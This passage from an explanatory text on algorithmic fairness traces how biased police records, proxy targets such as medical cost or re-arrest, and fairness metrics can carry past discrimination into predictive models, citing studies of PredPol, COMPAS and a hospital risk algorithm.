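The admissions program at St George's discriminated because its author made it copy the decisions of selectors who discriminated. Other models learn from records of things that happened to people, and discrimination can enter those records less directly, through more steps. These steps are easiest to follow in police data. Someone commits an offence, a victim or an officer notices it, and an officer writes it down. A software company then chooses which records to use, its model recommends where to send patrols, and the patrols produce the next records.

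Predictive policing uses such records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The best-known product, PredPol, divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and marks the ones with the highest predicted risk for extra patrols. Almost 60 US cities used it by 2015, as Jabri reports in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023).

### From conduct to record

An offence with a victim usually enters a police database only if the victim reports it and an officer records it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where middle-class people tended to report crimes and have their reports accepted, while police tended to reject reports from white working-class people. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

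The effects of the two decisions multiply. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries. In the first, victims report 60% of them and police record 90% of the reports. In the second, the figures are 40% and 70%. The database will hold 54 burglaries from the first area and 28 from the second, and a model trained on it will rate the first area almost twice as dangerous.

Crime reporting rates vary widely. A US national survey cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) found that victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Another study cited there found that assaults by Black people on Black victims had the highest reporting rate, at 44%, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial pairings. An analyst who tried to correct the records by assuming that Black neighbourhoods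 report less could therefore make them less accurate. Researchers can look for places whose records seem inconsistent with those of similar places, but *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) warns that finding such a place does not provide an estimate of how much crime is missing.

Police can also falsify records or get them wrong. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes New York commanders who went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept the figures for serious crime low. It also describes officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Data on race is unreliable too. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues,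 2020) notes that one person's recorded race can change between records in the same jurisdiction.

Some offences, such as drug possession, rarely have a victim who calls the police, so police records of them depend heavily on where officers look. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, used phone data to map the movements of more than 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent considerably more time in Black neighbourhoods, even after the researchers controlled for population density, socioeconomic conditions and crime-driven demand for policing. This difference was associated with about half of the racial disparity in arrests.

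### From records to training data

Richardson and colleagues examined whether records made during periods of police misconduct had reached predictive policing systems. They identified 13 US jurisdictions that were developing or using such a system while official investigations or court proceedings documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine, data from those periods was available to train or inform the system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

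In most places, Richardson and colleagues could establish only that tainted data were available, not that they had been used, because police departments and vendors had published too little. The clearest case is Chicago, where they found strong evidence that the police did use tainted data. A 2015 report by the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois had concluded that a significant number of the city's stops and searches were unlawful, and that these disproportionately affected Black residents. Chicago police also used location and arrest data to compile a "heat list" of about 400 people whom they expected to be involved in violence. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, describe the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the list who had no record of violence. In 2013 a police commander came to his home to warn him not to commit further crimes.

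Courts and governments can order a police department to reform, but Richardson and colleagues point out that these orders rarely deal with the department's existing records. A model may therefore keep learning from unlawful arrests after officers have stopped making them. Anyone who receives the data later will see an arrest, a date and a place, but nothing to show that a court condemned the practice that led to the arrest.

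Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, has argued that researchers should find and correct the biases in police data instead of rejecting the data outright. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), he removed or added between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a dataset to test how much bias a model can absorb. The model's parameters changed noticeably only when he removed a substantial number of crimes, though adding 10% was enough. This suggests that a model can tolerate some error. But the test measured changes in the parameters, not in which neighbourhoods get more patrols. Richardson and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate good records from bad when the department's whole way of making records is suspect.

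The choice of training data matters in the same way for language models, which learn from text collected from the web. *The Power of Absence* cites research on C4, a large collection of such text. Its makers dropped pages containing words on a blocklist, which disproportionately removed text about minority groups. Other filters, meant to select high-quality writing, favoured language associated with wealthier, more educated and urban postcodes. Engineers who are only trying to exclude abuse and bad writing can produce these results without holding any view about minorities.

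People can also be missing because nobody recorded them. *The Power of Absence* draws on the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, who studied the archives of the Haitian Revolution. French colonial officials could create documents about the people they ruled, most of whom could not create their own. The French government later decided which documents to preserve. Debiasing cannot fully repair this kind of absence, because giving more weight to the few records that exist from a neglected group does not supply the missing ones.

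### From training data to patrols

PredPol's founders published their model, which they based on the way earthquakes cause aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate λ in square r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the square's background rate and the sum covers every earlier crime there, each at a time tᵢ. Each crime raises the predicted rate for a while. The number θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how fast it fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, half of the increase is gone after about a week. The formula has no term for race, but it also has no term for how closely the police were watching.

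Lum and Isaac tested what this model would do with drug records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

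Lum and Isaac then ran the model for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In their words, the software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

The comparison assumes that people who use drugs commit drug offences where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which has defended the Oakland study, acknowledges this in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*. If people tend to buy or use drugs away from home, some of the gap between the two maps could reflect where offences actually happen. HRDAG replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. That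 makes the estimate reasonable, though it is built partly from national data. A gap of 200 to one would be hard to explain by travel alone.

### From patrols to new records

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime in the squares they visited, and added these crimes to the data for the following days. The model's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in those squares. This result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. HRDAG points out that it would happen even if the police began with perfectly representative records.

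Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with a model simple enough to solve. In the model, a police force has one officer and two areas, A and B.

1. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B.
2. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
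3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate, λ_A or λ_B.
4. If the officer finds one, the police add another ball of the same colour.

If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next ball added is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

When the two crime rates are equal, they cancel out, and the chance is area A's existing share of the records. If police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B, they will on average keep sending the officer to A 60% of the time. They will never learn that the two areas have the same crime rate, because they learn about an area only by going there.

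Ensign and colleagues prove that when the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B then has about 52% of the crime and should get about 52% of the visits. But once B has 80% of the balls, it receives 81.5% of the new ones, so its share keeps growing.

By this proof, the area with more crime eventually dominates the urn, whatever it held at the start. But the old records would still determine where the officer goes over any period that matters to a police force. If A starts with 80 balls and B with 20, and both grow at their average rates, B will not catch up until each has about 84 million.

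Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call from an area whether or not an officer is there. In the example above, if the police give equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, and both reflect the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts area A's final share of visits at 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when predictive policing is most useful. With rates of 10% and 20%, A should get 33% of the visits but gets 27%.

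Ensign and colleagues also offer a repair. If the officer visits A 90% of the time, the police should discard 90% of the crimes the officer discovers there and 10% of those discovered in B. This offsets the extra records produced by extra visits. In simulations with the Oakland data, the repair brought the predictions close to the correct rates and required no change to PredPol. This kind of feedback therefore has a technical solution, at least in a model with two areas, but the solution relies on officers and residents recording crime at its true rate. If officers treat the same conduct as a crime in one area and ignore it in another, discarding records in proportion to visits will not correct the difference.

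### Evidence from real deployments

PredPol had a strong reply to the Oakland study. The company said it did not use drug offences or arrests to make predictions, and relied mostly on crimes that victims report. Brantingham and George Mohler, another co-founder, also worked with Matthew Valasik to test for racial bias in arrests, using data from a field trial.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* describes a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 marked squares to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the squares on randomly selected days, and a human analyst chose them on the others. The officers did not know which map they had. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

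The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly, but arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the squares. The algorithm seems to have changed where police made arrests more than how many they made. The researchers attribute the increase inside the squares to the algorithm's better choice of high-crime places, because arrests did not rise as a share of reported crimes. That share was similar under both methods in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

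This is good evidence that, for these crimes and over these months, the algorithm did not make the ethnic pattern of arrests much worse than a human analyst would have. It cannot show that the pattern was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would find no difference if police arrested Black and Latino people unfairly on both kinds of day. They also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and by their figures only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public are arrests. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine how patrols become concentrated after long use of the algorithm, which is the problem the urn model describes.

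Data from victims' reports can be biased too. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked about 10,000 people whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The researchers generated crimes to match each district's level of victimisation, deleted the ones that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where people reported more. Relying on these predictions would lead to too little policing in districts where many victims had not reported crimes.

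Jabri studied the effects of patrols more directly. In November 2019 an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used. The software kept calculating the squares it would have marked under the old rule, but police no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare similar squares with and without the instruction to patrol. Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30% in squares that police were told to patrol, and it did not appear to move to neighboring squares.

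But the effects on arrests differed by race. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but did not fall proportionally among Black people. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents may also have risen. Some of these results were only marginally significant, so the size of the disparity is uncertain. The study still suggests a gap in the urn model, in which officers discover crime but never prevent it. If patrols deter burglary, there are fewer burglary records and the model sends fewer patrols, but if patrols find more traffic offences, there are more records and the model sends more. Whether a feedback loop grows or shrinks therefore depends on which crimes the model uses.

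A city that went back from predictive software to ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police map recent crimes and patrol the densest areas, would not necessarily avoid the effects of its old records. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing in simulations using crime records from Baltimore, and found that all the methods were prone to feedback. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol distributed police between Black and white neighbourhoods most evenly, relative to crime, in six of eight settings. But the researchers concluded that its bias grew faster and might be worse in the long run. In some settings the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods.

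The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined predictions that PredPol had sent to police departments. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software directed patrols to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. These figures cannot show how much of the pattern came from biased records and how much from real differences in crime.

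### When the record is accurate

Real differences in crime can have an unjust history too. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose testing whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. They compare a model that predicts crime from past locations with a system of evenly spaced cameras that detects crimes in progress. The cameras would still work in a society that had never had segregation, but they argue that past crime locations would be much less informative there because crime would be spread more evenly. Some locations, such as busy stations, are exceptions because they would attract pickpockets in any society. If evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues want institutions to be more cautious about using it to punish people.

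The test requires knowing what the injustice caused, and housing shows how difficult that can be. From the 1930s, US federal agencies helped decide which neighbourhoods could get mortgages on good terms. Loi and colleagues cite a causal analysis by Aaronson and colleagues (2021) that links redlining to lower home ownership and property values. They also cite studies that associate it with worse health and, among people who grew up in redlined areas, a greater risk of being victims of violence as adults.

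An applicant whose grandparents could not get a mortgage may have inherited no house, have smaller savings, and live at an address where property is worth less as collateral. A bank's records could include all of this without containing any errors to fix.

Researchers disagree about which policy did the damage. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods on maps and coloured the lowest grade red. The Federal Housing Administration decided which mortgages the government would insure. The red areas were often poor before anyone drew the maps, so a difference today between the two sides of a map boundary does not prove that the boundary caused it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the boundary, for example by comparing places that were similar beforehand. A loan model would learn much the same thing whichever agency was responsible,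 but the answer matters for proposals such as reparative lending. A scheme that used the old maps to decide who qualifies would miss people harmed by the insurance rules outside the red areas.

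## How does the choice of what to predict carry discrimination forward?

Even a bank with complete and accurate files has to turn its wish for "good borrowers" into a target for a model to predict. Data scientists call this "problem formulation", and it can carry past discrimination into the model.

### From a vague aim to a target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe this work at a US company where one of them spent six months as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

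The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Each dealer had its own rules, so the staff planned to predict which dealer would accept which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they could not build the model without that information. The business analysts turned to credit scores, which the company had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the target became whether a person's score exceeded that number. For people with scores near 500, the best models did little better than random guessing, and the company halted the project.

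Matching people to dealers would have given most of them some chance of an offer, but it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past approvals. The cutoff at 500 might have led dealers to consider customers they usually refused, but it would have excluded everyone below it, including people some dealers would have accepted. Passi and Barocas think the choice between these targets depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or about correcting dealers' biases.

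The staff did not explicitly debate this. The data they had, and the price of buying more, influenced the choice far more than any view about fairness. One analyst did point out that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as a divorce or unstable income, and that the company could not tell which applied. The analyst was explaining why the predictions were poor, not raising an ethical objection.

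### Measuring the wrong thing accurately

Need for medical care, skill as a teacher and reliability as a borrower are all constructs, and every proxy for them involves an assumption. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from unstated and untested assumptions of this kind. One of its examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit whose system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits, although the system had recorded both payments correctly.

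Social scientists have long tested measurements for reliability (repeated measurements give similar results) and validity (they capture what they are supposed to). Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. For example, content validity requires a proxy to cover the whole construct and nothing else, and predictive validity requires it to predict related facts not used to build it. They also warn that two measures can agree because they share a fault. COMPAS scores, for instance, would probably correlate with the scores of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes.

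Computer scientists more often test whether a model predicts its target for people it has not seen before. An invented example shows why this is not enough. A hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest need, N, but its model predicts their cost, C. For each unit of need, the hospital has spent $1,000 on white patients and $800 on Black patients:

C = 1,000 × N for white patients

C = 800 × N for Black patients

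Suppose the model predicts cost perfectly, but a white patient with a predicted cost of $8,000 has 8 units of need while a Black patient with the same prediction has 10. Better spending data cannot close this gap, because the model already predicts spending without error. Testing the model on new patients would not reveal the gap either if the same pattern of spending produced their labels.

Some technical researchers have taken up this point. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls for protocols for checking whether prediction targets are valid, but lists them as future work.

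### Cost as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this problem in a commercial product that affected millions of US patients. Outside researchers rarely see how such a product works, but this team had its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later medical records.

Hospitals used the product to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive, and hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The product took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above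 the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The product's cost predictions were close to calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

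The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing averages would have hidden this, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic, take time off work or find child care. They also cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients' pain differently, and that Black patients trust the health system less. Some studies trace part of this distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In a randomised trial, Black patients took up more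 preventive care when their doctor was Black. Obermeyer and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates that removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same risk score would have raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation did not test a new algorithm, so the result measures the size of the disparity rather than the change a hospital could expect from a better model.

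Debiasing the original scores to meet demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and almost 18% of those automatically identified, so equal selection rates would have required the hospital to choose fewer of them. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in lung cancer screening. In data from a national trial, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people had a risk above the recommended threshold of 2%. To screen 62% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, and would miss some who could expect to benefit.

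### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, one predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
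|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to health nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, though this was a much smaller change than in the simulation. The health model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

Doctors had done little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

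The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the algorithm predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The 84% refers to excess illness at a given score, not to places in a programme. It comes from an experiment that the two sides hoped to develop into a future version of the product.

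This repair is good evidence that technical methods can help. It used the existing data and training process, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress that it required no special statistical technique for fairness. But somebody had to suspect that spending relative to need differed by race, and then compare the scores with medical records. They needed fairly little history, since they had to know that equally sick patients had not received equal care, but not whether distrust or transport was the larger cause.

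The new label also depends on past care, because a hospital can count a chronic condition only after a patient has come in and a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go undiagnosed, the true excess is larger than 7,758.

### What should replace cost?

Later research supports the case against cost as a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in September 2025, tested AEquity, a measure meant to help developers choose a target. The measure differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients classed as high-risk by total cost, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero when chronic conditions determined who was high-risk. Racial differences remained among lower-risk patients.

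Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, question the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator will have high costs but can gain little from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin might avoid serious complications with a coordinator's help. They studied 9,266 patients in Washington State with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by predicted risk of an emergency or hospital visit, while another switched to ranking them by how much outreach was likely to reduce that risk.

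The switch led to 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, with similar effects across racial groups. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, and some of the researchers worked for the company that provided the care. Both methods chose from the same 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of a visit, so a sick person who seldom reached a hospital could be missing from both lists.

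A target based on benefit can also carry discrimination forward. Coots and colleagues discuss a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. The model might therefore give them lower priority for screening because of disadvantages unrelated to how well a scan works.

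Spending is still the target in parts of US health policy. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, from August 2025, explains that the government adjusts payments to Medicare's private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, by predicting what each member's care will cost. Spending is a more natural target here because the payments have to cover the plans' costs. But if members of a group have received too little care, predictions based on their past spending will set payments too low to correct the shortfall.

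Records of care can also determine who counts as disabled. According to *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, published in May 2026, the methods that states use to identify medically frail adults miss most people with functional disabilities, and disproportionately miss Native American, Black and rural enrollees. The proposed redesign would recognise more diagnoses, draw on shared medical records and stop requiring a physician's certificate, which is harder to get for people who rarely see a doctor. It narrows the racial gaps, but reducing the differences between rural and urban people of the same race would need other measures.

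### Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending

The documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Police therefore decide much of what the label records. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, the label counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Judges also influence the data, because only people who are released can be arrested again. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note that developers usually leave detained people out of the training data for this reason.

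ProPublica calculated that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Both ProPublica and Northpointe used official records to determine who had reoffended, so their figures could not show whether police had been equally likely to arrest Black and white people who did the same things.

A hospital can compare predicted costs with blood tests, but a court has no similar check on crimes that nobody detected. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse in this situation. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If police there catch a larger share of offenders, that person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record.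 A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly rate this person as more likely to be arrested again, but they may be no more likely than the other person to commit a crime.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for a model whose prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y if

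Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, Y is crime, Y′ is arrest and Z is the level of policing.

The researchers applied this to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They had data on re-arrests but had to simulate reoffending, under a range of assumptions about how crime varied by neighbourhood among people with similar ages and arrest records. The model without location predicted crime better when they assumed less crime in heavily policed areas, but the model with location did better when they assumed sufficiently more crime there. A developer cannot tell from arrest data which assumption is right, and so has to rely on other knowledge of policing and crime.

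The same approach worked on a synthetic version of the hospital data, where the researchers could check the results against patients' later health. They kept future cost as the target but removed past spending and demographic details from the features. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients. Developers who know enough about how a poor label arose can therefore reduce its harm even when they have no better one.

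Green and Hu's objection to COMPAS would hold even if crime were recorded perfectly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that crime rates also depend on how the law defines crime. The available records can limit the choice of target too. Ben Green argues, in Weinberg's summary, that COMPAS favours imprisonment because researchers have measured reoffending in a form suitable for machine learning, but not many non-punitive alternatives.

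### Child welfare and hiring

Child protection agencies want to know whether a child is in danger, but their files mostly record what officials and other adults did. The screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has predicted two such actions: whether someone would report the child again and whether the agency would remove the child from home.

Whether a family is reported again depends partly on how many people could report it. Suppose two families look after their children equally well, and each contact with a teacher, nurse or welfare official has a 2% chance of leading to a report. A family with five contacts a year has about a 10% chance of at least one report, and a family with 25 has about a 40% chance. A model that predicted reports accurately would rate the second family four times as risky because it relied more on public services.

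Removal is a closer measure of serious harm because an agency and a court have to judge the case first, but this means their past judgements define the label. If they removed children from poor or Black families more readily than from others in similar circumstances, the model will predict removal more often for those families. A high score can also prompt the investigation that leads to a removal, which would make the prediction look correct.

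Employers have more choice about what to predict. Passi and Barocas use the example of a company that wants "good" sales staff and settles for people with high predicted sales. Companies also use managers' ratings, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite research finding that race and gender bias affect them. With ratings, the employer's own managers supply the label, and they have rated only people the company already hired. Sales figures leave out a manager's opinion of the employee, but they still reflect the manager's decision about who gets the best customers.

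Replacing opinions with numbers can introduce new faults. Many US school districts estimate teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents.

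### Which targets have a better substitute?

Health care has the best alternative targets, because hospitals can measure illness in several ways that do not depend on spending. Employers can often find an alternative target too, for example by giving all applicants the same work task and hiding their names from the graders. If two targets serve a business equally well, it can use the one that produces the smaller disparity.

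Developers who predict re-arrest or child maltreatment have no comparable replacement label. Surveys can estimate how much crime goes unrecorded in a population, but they cannot supply a trustworthy label for each defendant. Hospital injury records depend less on a child protection agency than its own decisions to remove children do, but serious injuries are rare and neglect often leaves none. Developers in these fields can choose features more carefully and test how much their results depend on assumptions about the missing data, but they cannot check a new label against something much closer to the truth, as the manufacturer did.

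A better label also doesn't help if the institution's aim is the problem. Passi and Barocas describe how US universities predict what discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller awards for richer students, who will pay the rest of their fees. Over four years, this brings in an extra $240,000. The poor student loses the scholarship even if the model predicts exactly what the university wants to know.

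## Can fairness measures tell an unjust history from a just one?

A developer who predicts re-arrest is working with the product of two unknown numbers: the share of people who commit an offence, and the share of offenders whom the police record. If the police make no false records, then in each group g

recorded rate in g = recording probability in g × true rate in g

The developer knows only the recorded rate. A recorded rate of 6% could mean that 20% of the group offended and the police recorded 30% of them, or that 10% offended and the police recorded 60%.

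### Two histories behind one dataset

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In History 1, 200 people in each group offend, but police watch B more closely and record 60% of its offenders, compared with 30% in A. In History 2, 200 people in A and 400 in B offend, and police treat the groups alike, recording 30% of the offenders in each. In both histories, police records contain 60 people from A and 120 from B.

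A model then flags exactly the people in the files.

| | History 1, group A | History 1, group B | History 2, group A | History 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who offended | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| People recorded and flagged | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Share of recorded people flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of unrecorded people flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
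| Share of offenders flagged | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The model makes no errors when measured against the records, so it meets equalised odds and calibration in both histories. It fails demographic parity in both, because it flags 6% of A and 12% of B. The results differ between the histories only when we compare the flags with what people did. The true positive rates are then 30% for A and 60% for B in History 1, and 30% for both groups in History 2, but nobody can calculate these rates from the files.

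Adding features such as age or address doesn't help tell the two histories apart if those features are related to group and record in the same way in both. The two datasets are then statistically identical, so any measure gives the same result for both.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proved a similar result in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They constructed two scenarios in which group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in such as the profession of a person's great-great-grandfather. In the other, the chance of repaying a loan depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth. The first score looks like profiling and the second does not, but a test that uses only group, outcome and score must pass both or fail both. Access to the features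 helps little unless somebody knows what they mean or makes assumptions about what causes what. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) likewise proves that two different causal structures can generate the same data.

History 2 also leaves open why more people in B offend. Segregation and underfunded schools might be responsible, or B might just have more young men. Zajko distinguishes inaccurate data from accurate but objectionable patterns. Mitchell and colleagues call the first statistical bias and the second societal bias. History 1 involves statistical bias. History 2 involves societal bias if segregation caused the difference, and arguably neither kind if age did.

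### Evidence from outside the data

To tell the two histories apart, researchers need a measure of offending that does not depend on the police. If they surveyed everyone confidentially and people answered honestly, they would find that 20% of each group had offended in History 1, compared with 20% of A and 40% of B in History 2.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) explains that the results of this kind of research differ by offence. For violent offences in the United States, the racial distribution of people arrested is in line with victims' reports about offenders and people's reports of their own offending. One study found that white offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. Drug offences look more like History 1, since Black and Hispanic people who commit them are substantially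 more likely to be arrested than white people who do. The paper points out that many risk tools still count arrests for any new crime, including drug crimes, so one label can combine both kinds of record.

Surveys also have a recording probability. If offenders in B were half as likely as those in A to admit an offence, a survey in History 2 would find equal rates, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that they were in History 1. Victims' reports have different weaknesses, so a finding is more convincing when both sources support it. Neither source can show whether segregation or age explains the extra offending in History 2. Answering that question requires causal research, like the studies of redlining described earlier.

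The answer matters because a repair that works in one history can cause harm in the other. Suppose the developer cancels half of B's flags at random, leaving 60 in each group, so that the model meets demographic parity. In History 1, the model then flags 30% of the offenders in each group. In History 2, it flags 30% of the offenders in A but 15% in B. If most victims of B's offenders also belong to B, people in B then get less protection than people in A.

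The lasting remedies differ too. In History 1 the police need to change how they patrol and record. In History 2 the police already treat the groups equally, so reducing the gap means dealing with whatever makes more people in B offend.

### Stating the assumption openly

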